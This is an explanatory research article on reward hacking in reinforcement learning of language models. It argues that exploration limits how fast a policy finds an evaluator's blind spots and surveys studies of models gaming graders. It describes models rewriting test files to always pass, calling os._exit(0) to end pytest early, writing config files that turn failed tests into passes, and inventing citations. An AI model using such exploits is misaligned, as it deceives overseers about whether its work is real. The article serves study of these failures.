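# Exploration as a limit on how fast reinforcement learning finds an evaluator's blind spots

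## How a model comes to be rewarded for an evaluator's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, an evaluator grades them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to teach models to follow instructions, answer questions helpfully, and solve math and coding problems.

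If the grader gives high scores to some class of bad outputs, reinforcement learning can make the model produce more of them, a failure known as reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as behaviour that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong". Training can reward only what the model has generated, so a grading mistake cannot have this effect until the model produces an output that the grader wrongly accepts. Researchers call trying varied outputs exploration. It limits how fast the model can learn to repeat wrongly rewarded outputs, though how tight that limit is remains an open question.

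### The training loop

In each training step, the model being trained, called the policy, generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch. The policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, so it can respond to the same prompt differently on different tries. Each response sampled during training is called a rollout. An evaluator assigns each rollout a numerical reward, and the training program subtracts a baseline from it. The difference, called the advantage, sets the size and direction of the update, which makes a rollout more probable if its reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts.

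Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small open model on mathematics problems with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 256 rollouts per step and 76,800 over a run of 300 steps.

This kind of training is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from its own current samples rather than from a fixed set of good answers. An output that never appears among the rollouts gets no reward, however highly the evaluator would have scored it. It may still become somewhat more probable indirectly, because all outputs share the same parameters and an update that favours one answer also favours similar ones. The textbook makes the same point about agents in general, saying that an agent that always picks the same action may never discover a better one.

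Lyu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the rollouts for a prompt with each other instead of with a separate estimate of how well the policy should do. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. If seven fail and one passes, the passing rollout gets a large positive advantage and is strongly reinforced, whether it solved the problem or fooled the evaluator.

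Many recipes also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This is called a KL penalty because the difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the penalty even to a model whose only purpose is to find flaws in a reward model, to keep its outputs within plausible language and away from degenerate strings that score highly for no good reason. Lyu and colleagues left the penalty out of their runs.

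### Who or what does the grading

The original evaluators in this kind of training are people, who score answers or pick the better of two. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a set of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then replaces the raters during training. It learns to reproduce the raters' consistent mistakes and adds errors of its own.

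An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs, either from a written instruction or after fine-tuning for the task. Judges can fail in ways no human would. Lyu and colleagues audited a small model built to check mathematics answers against a reference solution, and found that it accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

The evaluator can also be a program. For code, it is often a test suite that runs the policy's program and reports pass or fail. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment of this kind in *Countdown-Code*. The policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can write to both the problem file and the test file. It can therefore pass by finding the expression, by changing the target to something easier, or by rewriting the test so that it always returns "True". The arithmetic is easy to check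 separately, so the experimenters can compare the reward the policy receives with the reward it deserves. They count a rollout as reward hacking when the test passes but the answer is wrong.

A blind spot is a class of bad outputs that an evaluator accepts as good, and an exploit is an output that earns reward through a blind spot. The lone bracket and the rewritten test are both exploits. Neither term implies that the policy is aware of what it is doing.

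### A rater who never opens the references

Suppose a human rater grades answers to research questions and never opens the cited references. The rater has a blind spot for invented references, because one with a believable author, title and year looks the same as a real one.

The rater is a simplification, but there is some evidence about how graders treat citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question, and a second set of 169. The annotators had access to the sources. In the larger set, a lead of one standard deviation in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. In the smaller set, annotators marked down answers whose in-text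 citations did not match the reference list. A person can see all of these features without opening a source, so such preferences can form from appearance alone. The analysis did not test whether the annotators caught false references, so it does not show that they were careless.

LLM judges given only the text are in the same position as the imagined rater, however careful they are. The four that Hou and colleagues tested could not look anything up, and they favoured diverse citations more strongly than the humans did. In the larger set, the same lead in diversity was worth 1.8 points with the humans and between 5.2 and 7.5 points with the judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for answers with citations "regardless of actual correctness" among the known biases of such judges. But the bias is not universal. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), working five to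 seven genuine references into each of a set of answers did not sway GPT-4o-mini as a judge. So adding a reference does not automatically raise the reward. Inventing one helps where an answer needs support and the policy has no real source to offer.

Discussions of reward hacking tend to conflate three separate facts. First, the rater accepts invented references, whether or not anyone trains a model on the ratings. Second, the policy could identify which of two answers this rater will prefer, even when that answer contains an invented reference. Third, when given an ordinary research question, the policy produces an answer with an invented reference and gets the reward.

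A policy can be rewarded for fabricating references even if it has no information about its rater, because language models sometimes make up references by mistake. If the rater rewards these fabrications, training reinforces them. A policy may also have been trained on a great deal of text about graders who do not check sources, yet keep citing real papers because it has almost no probability of generating fabricated ones. In that case, its information about the rater has no effect on training.

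### The threshold argument

A familiar argument in AI safety goes from the rater's error to the policy's prediction of it, and from there to the exploit. Its fullest statement is by Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains one very capable model, "Alex", with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, and takes only the obvious safety precautions. The part of the essay that concerns training has roughly these premises:

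1. Human raters make systematic errors, so in some situations a false or manipulative answer scores higher than an honest one. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would lose reward by reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun.
2. A capable enough model can predict these errors. The ratings, the interactions with people and the model's general reading all carry information about what raters look for and what they miss.
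3. More careful raters do not remove the problem, since they have errors too, and the advantage moves to whatever those errors are.
4. Training pushes the model toward the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Cotra concludes that the model would learn to "play the training game", meaning that it would behave as raters want to see it behave, and depart from what they intend wherever that scores better. She argues that honesty would score as well as this strategy only if training contained no situation in which the model could tell that dishonesty would score higher. She expects the direct harm during training to be limited, and worries more about what such a model would do once people lose close control of it.

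The threshold comes from Jacob Steinhardt, in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023). Steinhardt defines deception by its effect on reward: misleading the supervisor instead of doing the task, because that scores as well or better. The definition does not mention intent, so a fabricated reference that slips past a rater can qualify. He then supposes a scale from 1 to 7 on which a good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that goes unnoticed gets 6.5, and one that the rater catches gets 1. If the deception succeeds with probability $p$, it pays on average when

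$$6.5p + 1(1-p) > 6,$$

that is, when $p$ is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could succeed 90% of the time would then never deceive, and one that could succeed 92% of the time always would. Steinhardt adds at once that the real change would be smoother, because the chance of success varies from one input to the next and deception would appear first on the inputs where it is safest.

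With his numbers, a rater who checked one reference in five would bring the average score for an invented reference down to 5.4, below the 6 for an honest answer. If the rater checked only one in twenty, the average would be about 6.2, so inventing references would score higher than answering honestly, as it does when the rater never checks.

In its strong form, the argument from the two pieces is that once a model can predict its evaluators' errors well enough, deception earns more reward than honesty, and human feedback then fails. Cotra and Steinhardt are both more cautious. Cotra's conclusion depends on stated assumptions about how companies behave and how far the training method scales, and Steinhardt gave a probability above 50% that emergent deception and optimization will both lead to reward hacking in future models.

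### The missing premise

Steinhardt's inequality shows which of two behaviours would score better on average if the policy did each many times. It does not explain how a policy that now does one comes to do the other. For that to happen in training, the policy must sample the higher-scoring output, while the evaluator is grading, often enough for the updates to take hold. Lyu and colleagues start from this premise, writing that a pattern can be reinforced "only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards ...".

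In a footnote, Cotra explains that by "incentivized" she means only that the model would get more reward for playing the training game than for the alternatives. She treats whether training would find this behaviour as a separate question, but believes it would, and gives some of her reasons in the essay's appendices. If the model tried such a move even once while exploring, the reward would reinforce whatever had led to it. A pretrained model also starts with a lot of information about people and reinforcement learning, so it might learn to maximize reward "nearly immediately". And she thinks it rash to assume that training will be too weak to find a better-scoring strategy just when that would be convenient.

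The first of those reasons assumes that the model has already tried an exploit and explains what follows. Explaining how the model comes to try one is harder, and *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) shows where this step is usually left out. The model never receives the reward. The training program uses it, after the model has acted, to decide which behaviour to make more probable. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit, whereas the usual picture is of a dog working for biscuits. In the common short version of the argument, people can be fooled into giving reward, so models will take advantage of this to get more of it. Restated in Ringer's terms, the argument starts from actions the model has already taken, and those actions must include exploits.

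Ringer allows a second route to deception. Training might produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely tied to its score, and such a model could become deceptive by working out that deception serves that goal. Cotra's training game had seemed certain to Ringer, but after drawing this distinction, Ringer came to see it as something that could happen once training had induced such goals.

Experiments confirm that reinforcement learning can fail to exploit an evaluator's blind spot, even a large one. Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary copy of their policy against the judge that accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems. Only 5 of the run's 76,800 rollouts used any of the 14 kinds of exploit under study. Exploitation never set in by their criterion, which requires the share of outputs that use an exploit, are wrong and pass the judge to be at least 5 percentage points above its initial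 level at two consecutive evaluations. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, eight off-the-shelf models had the same chance to tamper with the problem or the test. Two learned to do so during reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

These results would probably not change Cotra's view much, because they come from models of at most a few billion parameters and she doubted that experiments on weak models reveal much about strong ones.

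In the appendices she likens such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether humans are dangerous. She would count it as evidence if researchers showed that a pretrained model has some capability, set up training that rewards using it, predicted that the model would do some other particular thing instead, and were right many times. The experiments follow part of this procedure, but they show only that a large blind spot and a reward for using it are not enough to make a model exploit it.

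An output with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ rollouts on average to appear once, and the updates then still have to make it common. The starting probability alone does not determine how long this takes. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to forecast when hacking comes to dominate a run's rollouts, reports that a policy with a higher hacking rate before training can take substantially longer to reach that point than one with a lower rate.

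Planning could shorten the time before a policy first tries an exploit. A policy that reasons before it answers could in principle predict a rater's error and exploit it within a single rollout. For example, it might write that the rater does not open references, and then invent one. The exploit's probability would then depend on how often the policy reasons this way and acts on it, and a model might produce on an early try an exploit that blind sampling would take millions of rollouts to reach. If such reasoning is common, being able to predict the rater's errors is almost enough for a model to start exploiting them, and Cotra's "nearly immediately" may be about right. If it is rare, a model can be able to predict those errors throughout a training run without ever exploiting them.

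## From knowing a rater's errors to producing outputs that exploit them

Most of what a language model learned in pretraining has no bearing on its answer to a particular prompt. A model that can recite the rules of cricket does not mention them when asked for a soup recipe. Similarly, a model that can predict which of two research answers a hurried rater would prefer may still cite only real papers when asked about soil chemistry. This is because the question resembles pages whose authors cited real work, and pretraining taught the model to continue text as those pages do.

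A policy can predict the rater perfectly and still have an arbitrarily small chance of inventing a reference in the answer about soil. The chance that the policy produces an exploit under normal sampling is the exploit's propensity. Rollouts come from ordinary task prompts, so propensity determines whether reinforcement learning has any instances of the exploit to reward.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could recognize reward hacks before any reinforcement learning. They described three tricks for passing a Python test suite without solving the problem, such as ending the test process with a success code before any check has run. In two-choice questions, they asked the model whether each trick was a reward hack or legitimate, and it identified the tricks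 as reward hacks. Recognizing a trick from a description is easier than thinking of it while writing a program. In the same study, a larger model from the same family rarely passed the tests after reinforcement learning alone, although all three tricks would have worked.

### Training strengthens what the policy already does

The general argument comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which appeared five months before Ringer's essay on the same theme. Turner mainly disputes the belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that care about reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He argues that training does not generally produce such agents, for a reason that also applies to exploits.

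In Turner's account, reward strengthens the decisions that led to it, so they become more likely in similar situations. When a person eats pizza with friends, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby and the company is fun. It does not strengthen thoughts about the brain's reward circuitry, because the person was not having any. Turner then imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward an AI for putting trash in a can. The AI may learn that the button drives its training. But no past update has strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed, so this knowledge does not motivate the AI to press it.

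Some well-known theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the best-scoring policy wherever the reward lies, but Turner argues that their conditions do not hold in practice. If they held for people, he writes, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents do not explore like that. A language model in training can try a bad answer with almost no harm to itself, but the possible answers vastly outnumber the rollouts in any run. Training may therefore not find an exploit even if it would score highest.

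Turner also considers an agent that presses the button by accident while exploring. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it does. Developers can't keep invented references away from a language model in this way, because any answer can contain one, so what matters is how often the policy writes them.

In a 2023 note, Turner restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods, which include GRPO, adjust a policy directly from sampled outcomes and do not plan with a learned model of the environment. He also wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet analysed.

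The second limit matters more for language models. An agent that starts from random parameters has no reasoning about graders for reward to strengthen, but a pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and cheating, and might reason about its grader in its first rollouts. If that reasoning led to an exploit and the exploit earned reward, Turner's argument implies that training would strengthen both. Olli Järviniemi, who praised the essay in a review beneath it, later added that reward-seeking behaviour is fully compatible with its point, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example.

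### Exploits that no rollout contained

The usual reply to Turner is that models generalize, so reward for one output can raise the probability of another that the policy has never sampled. Suppose the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces output $y$ for prompt $x$ and the rollout has advantage $A$. In its simplest form, the update moves the parameters $\theta$ by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other output $y'$ on some other prompt $x'$ then changes by

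$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The dot product is positive when the parameter changes that make $y$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely. If the policy had separate parameters for each prompt, the product would be zero across prompts, and rewarding an output for one prompt would never affect the outputs for another. In a neural network, the product is rarely zero. Turner makes the same observation in a footnote, using the example of someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear, and who can learn from this to run from large furry animals in general.

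With the imagined rater, this could happen in small steps. Early in training, the policy might overstate what a real paper found, and the rater, who never opens the paper, would accept the overstatement. The update that makes this more common might also make the policy more likely to attribute nonexistent papers to real authors.

Several experiments have found this kind of spread. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* fine-tuned models on demonstrations of simple, low-stakes hacks that each took a single response. The models then produced more complex hacks that were not in the demonstrations, including a multi-turn hack to win a game of chess.

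Khalifa and colleagues gave models that had learned to tamper with the small arithmetic environment programming problems from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. They showed the models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest. They then measured the share of programs passing the visible tests that cheated, for instance by copying expected answers from the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share was 4% before any of their training and 41% after it. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning on example solutions, and reinforcement learning in the arithmetic environment raised it to 17%.

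Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as a disposition spreading, since the models had learned to rewrite a test function in one setting and copied test answers in the other. Part of that contrast comes from the measurement, because the language model that labelled the HumanEval programs checked only for copied values and hard-coded results and would not have counted a rewritten test. Still, the rise is large, and the reinforcement learning included no HumanEval problems.

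In these experiments, training had already rewarded some exploit or shown the model examples of one. Generalization from a common exploit can lead a policy to a rare one, so the rare exploit's probability at the start of the run is a poor guide to when it will appear. Generalization does not explain where the first exploit comes from, and it can also make exploits less likely. If a policy gets most of its reward honestly, shared parameters may make honest work more likely on prompts where an exploit would have been rewarded. This may have happened with the six models that got better at arithmetic in the Countdown-Code environment and left the tests alone.

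### The same exploit, asked for and not asked for

A direct way to separate what a model can do from what it does is to measure both on the same exploits, as *Investigating reward hacking* does for code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a testbed of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checking program, and a secure checker provides the comparison. The easiest exploit is to put a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted code alters the inputs from which the checker computes the correct answers. The researchers put hints about each flaw into the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so a policy could at least in principle work out the exploit from its prompt.

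EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking by reinforcement learning alone, mostly with the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the model see feedback on its first attempt and try again. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In the example run it shows, the gap between the rewards from the flawed checkers and those from the secure checker grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many of the differences came from genuine attempts with bugs that a checker with too few tests had missed. EleutherAI reports no onset step because no run within its budget reached a high rate of hacking.

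When the prompt explicitly asked the models to look for hacks, they did learn to hack. The researchers set this result aside as too unlike any plausible way of training a coding model, but it is informative here because the flaws, rewards and models were the same. The instruction made the policy look for exploits more often, which was enough to change what training could reinforce.

The group then tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given examples. The researchers trained the models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types, with and without a request to find hacks. When asked, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of these new exploits. Without the request, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

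This is hard to explain by a threshold on ability alone. An auditor who measured only how well each model could find exploits on request would have rated the two about equal and missed at least a fivefold difference in how often they used one unprompted. If both models then began reinforcement learning at these rates, GPT-OSS would produce at least five times as many exploits as Qwen for the flawed checkers to reward.

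EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low unprompted rate also explains why the reinforcement learning runs on Qwen went so slowly. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the slow runs used the 8B and 14B models while the fine-tuning comparison used the 32B model. EleutherAI also had no matching reinforcement learning result for GPT-OSS.

Qwen 3 models can also learn to hack rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two environments that induce hacking in Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. The other is a medical conversation in which part of the reward is for sycophancy. The model probably needs little exploration to discover sycophancy, since chat models already tend to flatter people.

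Fine-tuning on examples mostly increased the models' propensity to exploit, making them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. In some cases it also added ability. For example, neither Qwen 3 32B nor GPT-OSS 20B could find a held-out exploit that EleutherAI calls "mock functionality replacement" before fine-tuning, but both showed some ability to find it afterwards.

### Demonstrations

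A developer could add such examples by accident. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions that a stronger model wrote. If the stronger model sometimes cheats and the developer keeps every solution that passes the tests, the training data will include solutions that passed by cheating.

Khalifa and colleagues reproduced this sequence in Countdown-Code. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write about 16,000 solutions to the arithmetic problems, without asking it to cheat. When the model could not find a correct expression, it sometimes rewrote the checking code or made the code always return "True". The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, of which roughly 190 (about 1.2%) were hacks.

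Khalifa and colleagues had trained eight off-the-shelf models without demonstrations, and two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack, fine-tuned them on o4-mini's solutions for five passes over the data, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models' hacking rate was close to zero after fine-tuning, but several learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. That figure describes when the hacking rate rises sharply, and the researchers give no numerical threshold for it. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

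A hacking rate close to zero can still supply enough samples for reinforcement learning to learn from. A policy that imitated its fine-tuning data exactly would hack in about one rollout in 83, so a batch of 32 rollouts would include a hack roughly every third step. On a chart of hacking rates, this policy would look almost the same as one that never hacks, but only this policy would give the training algorithm hacks to reinforce.

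One comparison shows that the hacks in the fine-tuning data, not fine-tuning itself, led to the hacking during reinforcement learning. The researchers removed the hacks, which made up 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model's true success rate rose to about 78%.

The examples also determined which exploit the model learned. After demonstrations and reinforcement learning, almost every hack by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overrode the test function, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no demonstrations, never touched the test file. Instead, it wrote an expression it could manage and changed the target number to match. Both exploits were available to both models, so the demonstrations seem to have taught one particular exploit as well as a general readiness to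 cheat. The demonstrated exploit was also more successful, with a final hacking rate of 96%, compared with 61% for the other.

#### How many examples it takes

Even after exposure to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked during training, and the hack rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether such models had been shown too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three small models on them.

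| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | slowest to start, about 80% in the end | earlier start, about 80% in the end |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | slowest to start, levels off near 40% | earlier start, about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | slowest to start, levels off near 19% | earlier start, about 45–52% |

The percentages in the cells are hacking rates during reinforcement learning, and "start" again means the point where the curve visibly rises. The share of hacks in the data changed both how soon hacking became dominant and the final hacking rate for the two Qwen models, but had little effect on the final rate for Llama-3.2-3B, where it mainly changed the timing.

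Llama-3.2-3B also allows a comparison across the two experiments. Roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions left it below 20%, while 100 hacks among 2,000 solutions took it to about 80%. This suggests that the effect depends on the hacks' share of the training solutions rather than their number. We would expect this if demonstrations work by raising the model's propensity to hack, since a policy that imitates its data will hack in proportion to that share. But the experiments also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

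The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, reaching a hacking rate of about 60%. When 5% of its fine-tuning data were hacks, the rate levelled off near 19%. The other 95% were honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the arithmetic and left it less to gain from cheating. If so, fine-tuning data can lower the hacking rate of a model that would have found an exploit on its own, even when the data contain some hacks.

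### Documents

Demonstrations give a policy both knowledge of an exploit and an example to imitate, so Countdown-Code cannot separate the effects of the two. Training on synthetic documents comes closer to supplying knowledge alone. Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, blog posts and reports that mention some fact, then continue pretraining another model on them. If the documents never show a model carrying out the exploit, any change in behaviour has to come from what they state.

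*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) describes a preliminary attempt at this by researchers at Anthropic. They wrote two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set, Claude always hacks its reward when it gets the chance, and in the other it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length, but neither contains a demonstration of it.

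The documents moved behaviour slightly in the direction they described. On tasks that invited some corner-cutting, the largest model in the study hacked 4.7% of the time before the documents, 9.1% after the first set, and 3.5% after the second. The share of its scratchpads containing reasoning about getting reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set. Among the smaller models, one did not hack more after the first set, and the smallest, which often failed to stay on task, did not hack less after the second.

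The rates were far lower for a blatant exploit. Hu, Wright and colleagues gave a model simple Python problems and the grading code, which included comments noting that a submission could overwrite the test function. After training on the first set of documents and then briefly on answer format, the model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without the documents, it tried in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded, so there was nothing to reinforce. At 256 rollouts per step, the size of the run by Lyu and colleagues, a 0.03% success rate would produce about one rewarded overwrite every 13 steps, which could be enough to start reinforcement.

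Ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect. After either supervised training on chat data or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, overwriting fell to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from it. Some of the subtler effects survived in weaker form. In a further experiment, the researchers took models whose reward-seeking had dropped to very low levels after supervised training and trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacks as well as proper solutions. All of them hacked more, including those not trained on the documents. The models trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents apparently still had an effect that no longer showed in ordinary behaviour but that reward could bring back.

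These documents contain little about any particular evaluator. The first set is based on seven facts, and only one is about Anthropic's training environments, namely that they are vulnerable. Two describe Claude, and four are general statements about reward and the agents that pursue it, such as that hacking is the most efficient way to maximize reward. The model could therefore hack more because it is acting in line with a description of itself, or of reward-maximizing models in general, without having learned anything new about where graders fail.

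#### Documents about the test environment

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, a different group at Meta and Duke University, produced a final set of about 49,000 documents about the evaluator, generated from seven facts. Three of the facts describe how a submission can defeat pytest, a common Python testing tool, by ending the process early, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or including a configuration file that changes failed tests to passed ones in the test report. Almost every fact also describes the behaviour as misaligned.

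The researchers trained four base models on these documents: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They then taught the models to follow instructions on 50,000 conversations filtered to exclude anything that mentioned the tricks. Finally, they ran 500 steps of GRPO on difficult competitive programming problems, with a prompt that did not mention reward hacking. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the flawed test suite and failed a stricter evaluator that the tricks could not fool.

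Hacking emerged in all four models. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly wrote the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started using the early exit later than the others and used it less often. The study provides only curves over training and doesn't state the step at which hacking began.

The controls suggest that the documents and the reinforcement learning were both necessary. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B that had only one of the two rarely passed even the flawed test suite. A model that had discovered any of the tricks would have passed often, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to have found one. The researchers do not report full hacking curves for these versions because they used them mainly to test whether hacking spreads from one model to another.

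The documents described the tricks as wrong, but training still reinforced them. Training can reward a model for knowing that a trick is wrong only if that knowledge changes the output in a way the evaluator scores. The results were similar when the group described the three tricks in the prompt instead of in documents. All four models learned to hack under each of five prompts, which ranged from one that asked for hacks to one that said only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly.

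Two features of the setup probably made exploitation easier than it would be elsewhere. First, the problems were so hard that the models seldom solved any honestly, and passing the tests earned four points while correct formatting earned at most one. A single working trick would therefore have scored well above the usual failed attempt. Second, the instructions given to the trained models mentioned that pytest automatically loads any extra files, which is most of what a model needs to know to see how a configuration file could be useful.

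At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced an earlier Anthropic experiment in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2026). One version again put the tricks in the prompt, and another put them in documents. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarizes that work, hacking appeared consistently in Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

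#### How close a fact is to an exploit

The document studies give the model statements, while Countdown-Code and EleutherAI's fine-tuning give it worked examples. The difference is small for one of the test-suite exploits, ending the process early. One of the seven facts includes the exact call it requires, `os._exit(0)`, so a model that has read that fact many times has practically read the exploit and only needs to write the call in the right place. The configuration file exploit takes more work because the model has to write code that alters the test report, and a document can mention such a file without including that code.

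The threshold argument assumes a model has information about the evaluator's error, such as that the raters never open references, which is further still from an exploit. None of the studies here tested that case. Researchers would have to train a model on documents that state this fact but don't mention anyone inventing a reference, then measure how often it invents references when asked an ordinary research question. The Meta and Duke documents name the exploits, and most of the facts in the earlier Anthropic documents are about Claude or about agents that maximize reward. A policy with information only about the raters would have to get from their habit to inventing a reference on its own, during a rollout, before any reward could reinforce it.

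## The arithmetic of finding and reinforcing a rare exploit

A policy that invents a reference in one answer out of a thousand will usually do so within the first few training steps, but at one in a million, a whole run may end before the evaluator grades a single invented reference. Two short calculations show how long the first reward takes to arrive and how fast the exploit then spreads. Both are idealized because they treat rollouts as independent draws, and the second also reduces everything a policy can write to two options.

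### The wait for the first reward

Let $p$ be the exploit's propensity and $f$ its acceptance rate. A rollout earns reward through the exploit with probability $pf$, so the first one to do so arrives after $1/(pf)$ rollouts on average. With $N$ rollouts per step, the expected wait is about

$$\frac{1}{Npf}\ \text{steps}.$$

The denominator is the exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The chance of at least one rewarded exploit within $T$ steps is $1-(1-pf)^{NT}$, or roughly $1-e^{-NpfT}$. The table applies this formula to 256 rollouts per step and an evaluator that accepts 60% of the exploit's uses.

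| Propensity | Expected wait | Chance of a rewarded exploit within 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5 steps | nearly certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 65 steps | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 650 steps | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,500 steps | 4.5% |

Acceptance and propensity affect the wait in the same way in the formula, but propensity can vary more. An evaluator that accepts 30% of uses instead of 60% doubles the wait, while the propensities of two exploits can easily differ a thousandfold. The wait also varies by chance, with about one run in ten getting its first rewarded exploit within a tenth of the expected wait and about one in twenty taking more than three times the expected wait.

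A single reward is rarely enough for an exploit to take over a policy's responses. Before training, 19 of 174,760 responses from Lyu and colleagues' policy contained one of their 14 exploits. At that rate, a judge that accepted every exploit would reward one about every 36 steps, or roughly eight in a 300-step run. In their run with an ordinary policy, five exploits were rewarded, which was not enough. They also trained a policy against a judge rigged to accept any answer outside the required answer box. Exploitation set in at step 150 of that run, after the policy had collected about 300 accepted samples.

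### How a rewarded exploit spreads

Suppose that on every prompt the policy either uses the exploit, with probability $p$, or makes an ordinary attempt. A single adjustable number $z$, the logit, sets this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The exploit earns $f$ on average and an ordinary attempt earns $q$, so the exploit has a reward edge of $\Delta = f-q$ and the policy's expected reward is $q + p\Delta$. The plain policy gradient moves $z$ in the direction that raises this reward. Since $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, that gives

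$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Rarity slows the exploit twice. The policy seldom samples it, so the average update to $z$ is small, and when $p$ is close to zero a given change in $z$ barely changes $p$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same form for GRPO, with the gap between the two options' average advantages in place of $\Delta$.

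While the exploit is rare, it grows at a relative rate of about $\eta\Delta p$, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Integrating from a starting propensity $p_0$ up to one half gives a takeover time of

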